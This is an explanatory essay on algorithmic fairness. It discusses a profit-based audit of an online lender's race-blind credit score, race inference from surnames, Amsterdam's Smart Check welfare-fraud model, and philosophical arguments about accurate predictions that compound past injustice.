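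They also cite an experiment in which giving people $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on their missed payments. A somewhat lower interest rate is unlikely to do more. But other research they cite found that a shortage of income or ready cash is a main cause of mortgage default, so the size of the monthly payment ought to matter. The price of a loan may therefore contribute more to defaults on mortgages than to defaults on the small bills that dominate young people's credit files.

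A lender could measure the effect of its own prices on defaults by offering the lower rate to a random sample of the people it would normally charge the higher rate. In Hill and Valley, half of the defaults the score predicted for this sample would not happen.

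## An audit of a US online lender whose score ignored race

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 personal loans that a large US online lender made in 2019. The data include everything the lender's scoring program took into account about each borrower, and how much each borrower paid back. The program did not use race or sex, because US law forbids it. Even so, the lender earned less on loans to Black borrowers than to other racial groups, and less on loans to men than to women. This suggests that Black borrowers and men got loans that were cheap relative to the risk they posed.

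### Judging prices by profits

The mortgage studies of the 1990s compared how often Black and white borrowers defaulted. That comparison is of little use for judging a lender that charges each borrower a different price, because a group may default more often but pay higher prices that offset the losses. Coots and colleagues returned to Becker's idea that discrimination should be visible in profits.

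Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 to 100 people, and 10 repay nothing. If it charges 20% interest, it gets back $108,000 and earns 8%. In a second group, 15 people in 100 default, so the lender has to charge about 27% to earn the same 8%. But if its score predicts only 13 defaults there, it will charge about 24% and earn only about 5.5%. An auditor who knows the returns can therefore detect a mistake in the score without seeing the score.

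Real loans have monthly payments, so the audit used the internal rate of return. This is the rate r at which the payments are worth exactly the amount lent:

L = Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here L is the amount lent and Cₜ is what the lender receives after t years. Coots and colleagues pooled the loans to each group and calculated r as if the pool were a single loan. The loans looked like this:

| Group | Share of loans | Default rate | Average yearly rate charged |
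|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48.0% | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| Black | 10.4% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| Asian | 6.1% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| Women | 39.6% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| Men | 43.4% | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Black borrowers paid about the same interest rate as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often. The same was true of men compared with women. The lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to the other racial groups. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women.

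Averages are more informative here than in the mortgage studies, because a lender that prices every loan by risk might aim for a similar return on all of them. But if the lender priced everyone in a group by the group's average risk, it could still earn that return on the group as a whole while overcharging the group's safest members.

The test also cannot detect discrimination in whom the lender turned away. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random and offer the rest fair terms, and the returns would not reveal it. Testing approvals requires identifying the applicants a lender only just accepted. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, did this at a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to its staff more or less at random. Whether a borderline applicant got a loan depended partly on who handled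 the application, which let the researchers estimate the profit on borderline cases. They found bias against immigrants and older people when they used the firm's preferred measure of long-run profit, but not when they used the short-run measure the firm used to judge its staff. The choice of profit measure might matter for the American lender too, since the return on one loan leaves out any later business with the same customer.

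### Risk aversion and shopping around

Risk aversion does not explain why loans to Black borrowers and men were less profitable. A lender might want higher returns on risky loans to compensate for the greater uncertainty, so returns could differ between groups even if the score were accurate. This lender did aim for higher returns where it expected more defaults. But loans to Black borrowers and men had more defaults, larger losses of principal and more volatile returns, so risk aversion should have made them more profitable.

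Another possibility is that Black applicants and men shop around more and accept only good offers. The loans they took would then earn the lender less even if its offers were fair. To check, Coots and colleagues used a second dataset of people who applied between 2021 and 2023, which included the lender's first offers. They fitted a formula that predicted the return on a loan from the borrower's risk, the loan's size and the rate charged, then used it to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for. Estimated returns fell for every group because they now included the safest applicants, who often go elsewhere, but the gaps between groups remained much the same.

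This involves some guesswork because nobody knows how people who declined a loan would have repaid it. Acceptance rates give a rough check. Black applicants accepted 16.4% of their offers and white applicants 13.4%, which is not what one would expect if Black applicants were choosier. Men accepted a smaller share of their offers than women (13.8% against 15.4%), so shopping around is a little harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap between the sexes.

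A lender can also charge more to people who seem unlikely to shop around. Bartlett, Morse and Stanton, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, offer this as one explanation for their finding that mortgage algorithms overcharged minority borrowers, though by 40% less than face-to-face lenders did. Coots and colleagues don't try to remove this kind of pricing from their results. They think a profit test ought to catch it, because US courts have refused to accept "market forces" as an excuse for unequal lending.

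### A score that misjudged two groups

If the lender wasn't being cautious and borrowers weren't outwitting it, the most likely explanation is that it misjudged their risk. Comparing its scores with actual defaults would test this directly, but the lender withheld the scores. Coots and colleagues instead trained their own model on the same information, again without race or sex. The model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but clearly understated Black borrowers' risk. It was also calibrated for men and slightly overstated women's risk.

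The lender's own program might not have had the same errors, so Coots and colleagues ran a second check using the interest rate as a stand-in for the hidden score, since the lender presumably charged more to borrowers it scored as riskier. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The two checks agree despite having different weaknesses, so the diagnosis is fairly convincing, though only for this lender. The loans date from 2019, so people were repaying them during the pandemic, when job losses and government relief may have changed who defaulted.

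Other scores err in the same directions. VantageScore understated Black borrowers' risk, and Coots and colleagues cite a study that found business credit scores understated minority owners' risk. COMPAS overstated women's risk of reoffending.

When they added race and sex to their model, it became calibrated for every group but hardly got better at distinguishing borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't. Given one of each, the original model ranked the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time, and the new model did so 66.7% of the time. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer the new model. This is consistent with Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt's theorem, whose guarantee is weaker for small groups.

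### Race inferred from a surname and an address

Since lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants about race, this one supplied estimates based on borrowers' names and addresses, and had none for about 15% of borrowers. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula for the chance that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to race r:

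P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

The sum runs over all races. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and an area is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is 0.4 × 0.03 / (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01), or two-thirds.

Regulators have relied on such estimates in several cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. The estimates are poor for Black people, partly because slavery left many Black and white Americans with the same surnames. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) tested BISG on pandemic government loans to small businesses whose owners had stated their race. For every Black borrower it identified correctly, it made more than two mistakes. On an online marketplace for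 business loans, BISG showed a gap of 1.3 percentage points between the approval rates of Black and other applicants. Classifying applicants from photographs instead showed a gap of 2.3 points.

Coots and colleagues used the probabilities as weights, so that a loan to someone with a two-thirds chance of being Black counted as two-thirds of a loan to a Black borrower. Even if every probability is right, this can shrink a real difference, as weighting by ZIP code did for VantageScore. Suppose each of 100 borrowers has an 80% chance of being Black, each of another 100 has a 20% chance, and the rest are white. The lender earns 7.4% on the first hundred and 8.6% on the second. Weighting gives 7.6% for Black borrowers and 8.4% for white borrowers, a gap of 0.7 points before rounding. Two quite different situations would produce these figures:

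- The lender earns 7% on every Black borrower and 9% on every white one, so the true gap is 2 points.
- The lender earns 7.4% on everyone in the first hundred and 8.6% on everyone in the second, whatever their race, perhaps because they live in areas with different job prospects. The true gap is then 0.7 points.

Weighting is right only in the second situation. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) propose a regression on the probabilities, which would give 2 points here. The regression is right only in the first situation, because it assumes that names and addresses make no difference once we know a person's race. An auditor who doesn't know borrowers' actual race can't tell from these figures which method is right.

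In practice, weighting often understates gaps. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested it on North Carolina's voter records, which include race. The true difference between Black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighted estimate was 24.1. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps in returns may be larger than they report. They got similar results when they assigned each borrower the most likely race, but that method relies on the same names and addresses. Xin and colleagues found that analyses using inferred race can exaggerate a gap as well as shrink it, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

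### What calibration would cost Black borrowers

Coots and colleagues estimated what would happen if the lender used the model that included race and sex.

| | Change in approval rate | Change in average yearly rate charged |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | about +1 point | little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | little change |

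The average loan to a Black borrower in 2019 was $8,668, and the higher rate would add about $3.50 a month to the payments, or nearly $130 over three years. People who no longer got a loan at all could lose much more.

The change would also be illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to use race or sex in this way, and many lenders go further to avoid being suspected of it. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of their compliance programmes, describes how they keep data on race from the people who build models and have a separate team check for bias. One person quoted in the study said nobody wanted "race or ethnicity, or anything like that in a model". At such a lender, the team checking for bias could discover the miscalibration, but the model builders could not use the most obvious remedy.

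A lawful remedy would be to find other information that explains the extra risk. Coots and colleagues suggest that Black borrowers may have fewer friends and relatives who can help them through a bad month, which a credit file doesn't record. They say it isn't clear what other information a lender could collect, or how easily.

Coots and colleagues hold that people who pose the same risk should pay the same price. By that standard, this lender treated Black borrowers too generously and women too harshly, and the ban on using race and sex prevents it from correcting this. They think the ban made sense when loan officers used their own discretion, but that it can produce unfair prices when an algorithm sets them. Goel, one of the four, has long defended this standard. In the abstract of a talk, reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)*, he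 acknowledges that it will typically conflict with a ban on using protected characteristics.

They add that gaps unrelated to risk might count as disparate impact under the 1974 Act. That argument has been weaker since April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its rules under the Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). But the Bureau's changes have prompted a lawsuit (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

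A critic could accept every figure in the audit and still object to the correction. Under the present score, a Black applicant and a white applicant with identical files get the same price. The calibrated score would charge the Black applicant more purely because other Black borrowers had defaulted more often, even if she would have repaid. If those borrowers defaulted more often because earlier discrimination left their families with less money to fall back on, she would be paying for a disadvantage that lenders may have helped to create. The audit has no evidence on whether that is the cause. The correction would also rely on BISG, so in practice it would charge people more for having certain surnames and living in certain areas. Some white people in mostly Black areas would pay more, and some Black people in mostly white areas would pay less.

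It is also hard to find anyone clearly wronged by the way present prices favor Black borrowers. Other racial groups would pay about the same rates after the correction, so the present prices seem mainly to reduce the lender's profits, and otherwise to harm the roughly one applicant in a hundred who would gain a loan. Women have a better complaint, since the score overstates their risk. But sufficiency requires correcting the score for both women and Black borrowers. Someone who would correct it only for women is applying a different principle, such as not adding to the burdens of groups that have suffered discrimination.

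The critic's position also has a difficulty, because Black borrowers' lower prices depend on something the lender doesn't know. If the lender started asking applicants about their savings, and the answers explained the extra defaults, its score would become calibrated without using race. Black borrowers' average rate would then rise about as much as if the score had used race. A critic who objects only to charging people for their race would have to accept that increase. A critic who still objected would be rejecting the idea that prices should follow risk when past injustice has shaped the risk, and would also object to a perfectly accurate score.

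## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Outsiders found the errors in the online lender's score when it was already setting prices. Amsterdam tried to catch such errors earlier. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that might contain serious mistakes, and tested it for bias before and during a trial on real applicants. After changes to correct an initial bias, the model did well on the tests before the trial, but in the trial it was biased in the opposite direction.

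Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because in a national scandal over childcare benefits the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021. When the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's code and documents, Amsterdam provided them and also ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law stopped it from sharing. Lighthouse published the findings in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

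### What the model learned from

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. Smart Check was meant to take over this first review. It scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes.

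The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. Its label, whether a case had been "investigation worthy", is a judgement, unlike a default or an arrest, and the city admitted that its staff could interpret it subjectively. The data also had a selective labels problem, like a mortgage lender's, because they covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, although the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

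### Choosing a definition of fairness

In City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), officials choose a fairness measure by answering a series of questions, which the city took from a University of Chicago toolkit. One question is whether they trust the labels. If they do, and the model can hurt the people it selects, they choose between three measures:

- the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group;
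- the false discovery rate, which is the same number divided by everyone flagged;
- the false positive rate, which is the same number divided by everyone who should not have been flagged.

The false discovery rate is the sufficiency-type measure, since it is 1 minus the predictive value that Northpointe cited in defence of COMPAS. The city considered it but chose the false positive share. It argued that the false discovery rate measures how efficient the predictions are, whereas the harm to vulnerable groups comes from needless investigations. It wanted every group to bear an equal share of those investigations.

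Officials who don't trust the labels are supposed to use counterfactual fairness instead. Given what Amsterdam admitted about its labels, the city could have ended up using this method, though according to the handbook, people rarely agree on the causal graph that the method requires.

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
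| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch people by the city's measure, but against Dutch people by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch people were more likely to be wrong. ProPublica and Northpointe had the same disagreement about COMPAS.

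The measures are connected by a simple formula:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

So if flags are equally reliable in two groups, and some are wrong, the false positive shares can match only if the model flags the same proportion of each group. But Hinsch's criterion requires sufficiency of decisions, which means flagging a larger proportion of the group with the higher base rate. The city's criterion therefore conflicts with Hinsch's whenever base rates differ and some flags are wrong.

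A model that meets the city's criterion can also wrongly flag a larger share of innocent people in one group than in the other. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch people and 60% of the non-Dutch people in the data deserved investigation. Suppose the model met the criterion by wrongly flagging 14 of every 100 people in each group. It would then flag 14 of the 53 innocent Dutch people (26%) and 14 of the 40 innocent non-Dutch people (35%). The difference would be small among ordinary applicants, because nearly all of them are innocent.

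### Reweighting the data

The city tried the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

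To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave cases that deserved investigation more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if they did not. It did the opposite for cases that did not deserve investigation.

Suppose there are 100 past cases in each group, and 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases deserved investigation. The usual method multiplies the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by 0.83, so that both count as 50, and adjusts the remaining cases so that they also count as 50 in each group. The model then learns as if the two groups had the same base rate.

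If the original difference came from prejudiced investigators, this removes the effect of their prejudice. If the difference was real, the model learns to understate the risk of non-Western applicants compared with Western ones, so the same score no longer indicates the same risk for both groups.

After reweighting, the false positive shares were almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people grew substantially. By Chouldechova's formula, groups with different base rates can have equal false positive rates and equal false discovery rates if the model misses a larger share of the bad applications in the group that has more of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off between the two rates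 when it calls it mathematically guaranteed.

Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened the difference. The city missed this because it did not compare applicants with and without children in its bias analysis.

Still, the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. In its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

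### The pilot

The city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
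| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model was supposed to send fewer people to investigators and find more problems among those it sent. According to Lighthouse Reports, it mostly increased the number of investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to identify a real problem.

A lower share of bad applications than among past cases would explain the excess of flags. Suppose that half of past cases deserved investigation but only 5% of ordinary applications do, and that good and bad applications otherwise look the same as before. The odds that an application is bad fall from 1:1 to 1:19, so the odds at every score also fall by a factor of 19. An application that scores 0.56 then has about a 6% chance of being bad, not 56%. The city could have corrected for this by raising the cut-off.

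Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, or 22% more women. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, a 22% gap would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. Without the actual numbers, it is hard to know how seriously to take the 22%.

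This may be why the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the final bias analysis as inconclusive. It also reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists. The journalists' account seems more reliable because it is based on counts of right and wrong flags, while the platform gives no figures. But the city produced those counts, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants.

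Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, stopped the project. The city council agreed the following April. Groot Wassink came close to demanding a certificate, because he required the city to be sure that the model did not discriminate, rather than just find no clear evidence that it did.

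### What the earlier tests could certify

The city's statement in the register may well have been true of the data it had tested. The pilot involved different applicants, and the investigators' decisions now had consequences, which may have affected what they judged to be a problem. A fairness measure depends on the applicants and the investigators' judgments as well as on the model.

Choosing sufficiency instead would not have avoided this. Suppose a score satisfies sufficiency among past investigations, where half of the cases in each group deserved investigation. Among ordinary applicants, however, 5% of Dutch people and 10% of non-Dutch people submit bad applications. The rates were equal among past investigations because caseworkers needed stronger grounds for suspicion before they investigated a Dutch person. By the same calculation as before, a score of 0.56 means a 6% chance of a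 bad application for a Dutch applicant and a 12% chance for a non-Dutch one, so the same model fails sufficiency among ordinary applicants.

If more people in one group start to get high scores but the outcome rate at each score stays the same, the score still satisfies sufficiency, while the groups' false positive shares, which the city measured, will usually diverge. An auditor can't know in advance whether to expect this kind of change or another, so a certificate based on past data would need an expiry date, or at least a plan for repeating the test on live decisions.

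### What the welfare clients wanted to know

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check from the start. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, to the use of so much personal data, and to the lack of democratic control. It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate.

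The city resolved the first objection by dropping age and some other variables, but no fairness measure could resolve the others. When only 3% of applications are fraudulent, even a good model raises mostly false alarms. If it caught 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, then for every 1,000 applications it would rightly flag 24 and wrongly flag about 49. All the measures the city considered compare one group with another, so a model that wrongly flagged a fifth of every group would pass the city's test.

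Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the reweighting itself was a mistake. He argued that a model could be fair to migrants on average but still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Hu makes a similar objection to calibration by race. De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

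De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved the model, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. But they were asking whether the city should score applicants at all, which more testing would not have settled.

### The case for having tried

The city's supporters can point out that Smart Check did little damage. It cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte, and was projected to save €2.4 million a year. The city tested the model on live cases, found that it did not work as promised, and stopped within months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

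The project also produced evidence that Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased. Few organisations check for this before they bring in an algorithm. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending Smart Check meant going back to those caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process was discriminatory and says the council's members had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time of the Pulitzer Center article.

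In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has it. He planned a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects whom the city investigates. The random checks would also provide data on people whom no caseworker had found suspicious, which Smart Check's developers had lacked.

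## Accurate predictions in an unjust society

Amsterdam's labels were questionable, and its model behaved differently on new applicants. A lender may avoid both problems and still refuse people because of past discrimination. Suppose Ruth, who is Black, applies for a loan. In the 1950s, banks refused mortgages in her grandparents' neighbourhood because its residents were Black. Her grandparents rented all their lives, while white families on similar wages bought houses that rose in value. Ruth's family therefore has no savings to help her through a bad month, and the lender correctly scores her as a higher risk. Its default records are accurate, it uses all the information it has, and its own prices did not cause the defaults.

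The lender has 2,000 applicants, and only family savings affect their risk:

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Score and true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family has savings | 600 | 200 | 5% |
| Family has no savings | 400 | 800 | 15% |

The score is calibrated within groups. The lender earns $100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $900 on each default, so it breaks even at a risk of 10%. It refuses everyone at 15%, who make up 40% of the white applicants and 80% of the Black ones. Suppose that without the housing discrimination, Black families would have had savings as often as white families. Then 400 of the 800 Black applicants refused would have qualified. Ruth is one of them, but the lender's records don't show who the others are.

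*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2020) distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data reflect. Better data can correct label bias but would not help Ruth, because her family really has no savings. Mayson (2019) draws a similar distinction in criminal justice, between distorted crime data and real differences in offending.

### Unfair, unjust and discriminatory

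Some of the disagreement about cases like Ruth's comes from using these three words interchangeably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people reserve "fairness" for how one person's treatment compares with another's, and "justice" for what each person is due. In the comparative sense, the lender seems to treat Ruth fairly, because it also refuses Tom, a white applicant whose family lost its savings when their restaurant failed and who poses the same 15% risk.

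Fairness can also mean treating people the same even when their risks differ. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people would think it less fair to search only the riskier passengers. Someone who applies this idea to credit might want lenders to ignore family savings altogether.

The distribution of savings is unjust whatever the lender does. A lender can therefore treat its applicants fairly in an unjust society, and doing so can prolong the injustice.

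The third question is whether the lender discriminates. It does not consider race, so this is not disparate treatment, unless being shut out of wealth is part of what race is, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account suggests. Whether it is disparate impact discrimination depends on what counts as a justification. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson 2021) describes a weaker and a stronger form of the disparate impact rule. Under the weaker form, the lender only has to show that its practice is the best way to meet its ordinary business goals. This is easy to show, since it would lose an average of $50 on each loan at 15%. Lending to all 800 Black applicants without savings would cost it $40,000, all the profit it makes on its other loans.

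The stronger form also requires the benefit to be large enough to justify the harm. The lender would have to weigh its $40,000 benefit against the harm of refusing 80% of Black applicants, including 680 people who would have repaid. The score's calibration is relevant to the first test but doesn't help with this comparison.

### Leaving the remedy to policy

Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns, and they would leave the remedy to policy. They point out that the Duke Power Company could have kept its diploma requirement if workers had needed a diploma to do the job, even though schools had failed many Black workers.

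Their view has the advantage of keeping the score accurate. If the lender marked Ruth's risk down to 5%, it would misinform its own staff and perhaps Ruth, who might borrow more than she could safely repay. The government can tax, compensate or subsidise on a scale that no lender can, and voters can hold it to account.

But Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and they do not say that a lender must always apply one cut-off. Eidelson, who is much more critical of accurate predictions, cites similar advice from Kleinberg and colleagues that decision makers with social goals should leave the prediction alone and change how they use it. Both sides could therefore leave Ruth's score at 15%, but they disagree about whether the score's accuracy answers the main moral objection to refusing her.

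The argument for leaving the remedy to policy is least persuasive if no policy is coming, and Ruth's family has already waited two generations. The argument is also a weak defence for a bank that itself refused to lend to her grandparents, since that bank may owe the family compensation. Hellman considers duties of compensation separately, and asks whether a lender that had no part in the original wrong has any reason to treat Ruth differently.

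### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman argues that acting on an accurate prediction can compound an injustice. For her, someone compounds an injustice by taking it or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and thereby making the victim worse off. One of her examples is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die during the term of the policy, so the price accurately reflects her risk. But the abuse is the insurer's reason for charging her more, so it now costs her money as well.

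In Hellman's lending example, Darnell's salary is low because employers have passed him over for being Black. A lender worried about race stops using income and uses machine learning to select other predictors, which turn out to be credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have damaged all three, since low pay makes it harder to keep up with bills and to marry, and the stress of discrimination harms health. Hellman concludes that new predictors will probably compound the injustice too, unless developers deliberately look for ones that discrimination has affected less.

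The idea also explains why the law might restrict neutral practices. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) traces the idea to a 1969 court decision against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

Compounding an injustice is only one reason against an action, and other reasons can outweigh it. Someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner was himself a victim of abuse. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending this reason may matter only at the margin. It might justify lending to an applicant with an 11% risk, who would cost Ruth's lender $10 on average, but it might not justify lending to one with a 15% risk, who would cost $50. An insurer that ignored abuse when its rivals did not would lose customers to them, so Hellman thinks legislation may be necessary, and many US states have passed laws on this.

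Ruth's case is harder for Hellman than Darnell's, because the banks wronged Ruth's grandparents. Hellman's examples mostly concern wrongs to the person now applying, and missing savings two generations later are hardly an immediate effect. Hellman could reply that Ruth is a victim too, because she grew up with less than she would have had in a just society. Hellman says something similar about Aliyah, a job applicant who lacks skills because the state underfunded her school.

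Another difficulty is how to treat Tom, who is as poor as Ruth and poses the same risk, but whose family suffered a misfortune rather than a wrong. Hellman leaves open whether we also have a reason not to compound misfortune. If we do, that reason covers almost everyone who is poor through no fault of their own, and it no longer has much to do with discrimination. If we don't, the lender has a reason to favour Ruth that doesn't apply to Tom.

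The lender would also need to know whose families had suffered an injustice. Hellman says that the lender can act on the best evidence available, and that its reason to act is stronger the more likely the injustice is. In the example, there is a 50% chance that a Black applicant without savings would have qualified if not for the injustice. But the lender can make that estimate only by considering race, which would be disparate treatment.

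### Whether the evidence depends on the injustice

Eidelson objects to Hellman that a lender can use an effect of injustice without using the injustice itself. Suppose a state refuses a prisoner early release because a personality test shows he is prone to violence. He is violent because his parents abused him, but the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes any other prisoner who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for his situation. Similarly, people without savings would probably be riskier borrowers even if no bank had ever discriminated, so Ruth's lender does not rely on the discrimination.

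Eidelson agrees that Hellman's insurer does something troubling, but gives different reasons. The insurer makes life worse for people who are already badly off, and it may seem to accept domestic abuse as an ordinary fact of business. In a reply that Eidelson quotes, Hellman maintained that compounding an injustice is wrong in itself and suggested that their intuitions might simply differ.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, turn a similar distinction into a test. They compare a program that sends police to places with high past crime rates with one that sends them where evenly spaced cameras have recorded a crime. Both send more police to poor minority neighbourhoods. But without segregation and underinvestment, past crime rates would probably be much less useful for predicting where crime will happen, while a camera would still show who was at the scene.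 Their test has four steps:

1. Identify why the evidence predicts the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of an injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar society without the injustice.
4. Ask whether the evidence would still predict the outcome there.

Loi and colleagues think that a person's postcode would probably not predict creditworthiness in a society without segregation, so postcodes fail the test. If a lender gave Ruth a calibrated score of 15%, the score might fail the test if it were based on her postcode but not if it were based on her savings. A check for sufficiency cannot distinguish these cases, because the score is calibrated in both.

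It is less clear whether savings pass the test. Loi and colleagues consider a drug that works less well in people with diabetes, which injustice has made more common in some groups. Diabetes passes because the drug would work less well for people with diabetes in a just society too. Unstable housing also predicts that treatment will fail, but only because patients miss appointments or can't store their medicine, so it fails the test. Ruth's savings matter because a medical bill or a lost job could stop her from paying. If a just society would protect everyone from such shocks, savings would predict much less there, which makes them more like unstable housing than diabetes. Whether savings pass therefore depends on which injustices we imagine away. Loi and colleagues reply that we need only reasonable confidence about such questions, which is easy to have about cameras but harder about savings.

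Evidence that fails the test can still be useful. Loi and colleagues urge caution in using such evidence to impose burdens, but think that its failure strengthens the case for using it to help. A lender that knew Ruth's risk came from having no savings could offer her a loan that let her skip two payments in a bad year. If that brought her risk below 10%, the lender would also make money.

### Inequality that follows race

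Eidelson himself objects to refusing Ruth because it helps preserve an inequality that tracks race, which he calls "patterned inequality". He argues that such a pattern does harm beyond the poverty itself. If Black people are poorer on average, employers and lenders have a reason to treat race as a sign of poor prospects. Some Black people then expect to be turned away and invest less in skills, which strengthens the pattern. Because friends and relatives are often of the same race, people in a group with few well-off members know fewer people who can help them with a job or a deposit. Stigma also makes other people less inclined to sympathise with the group.

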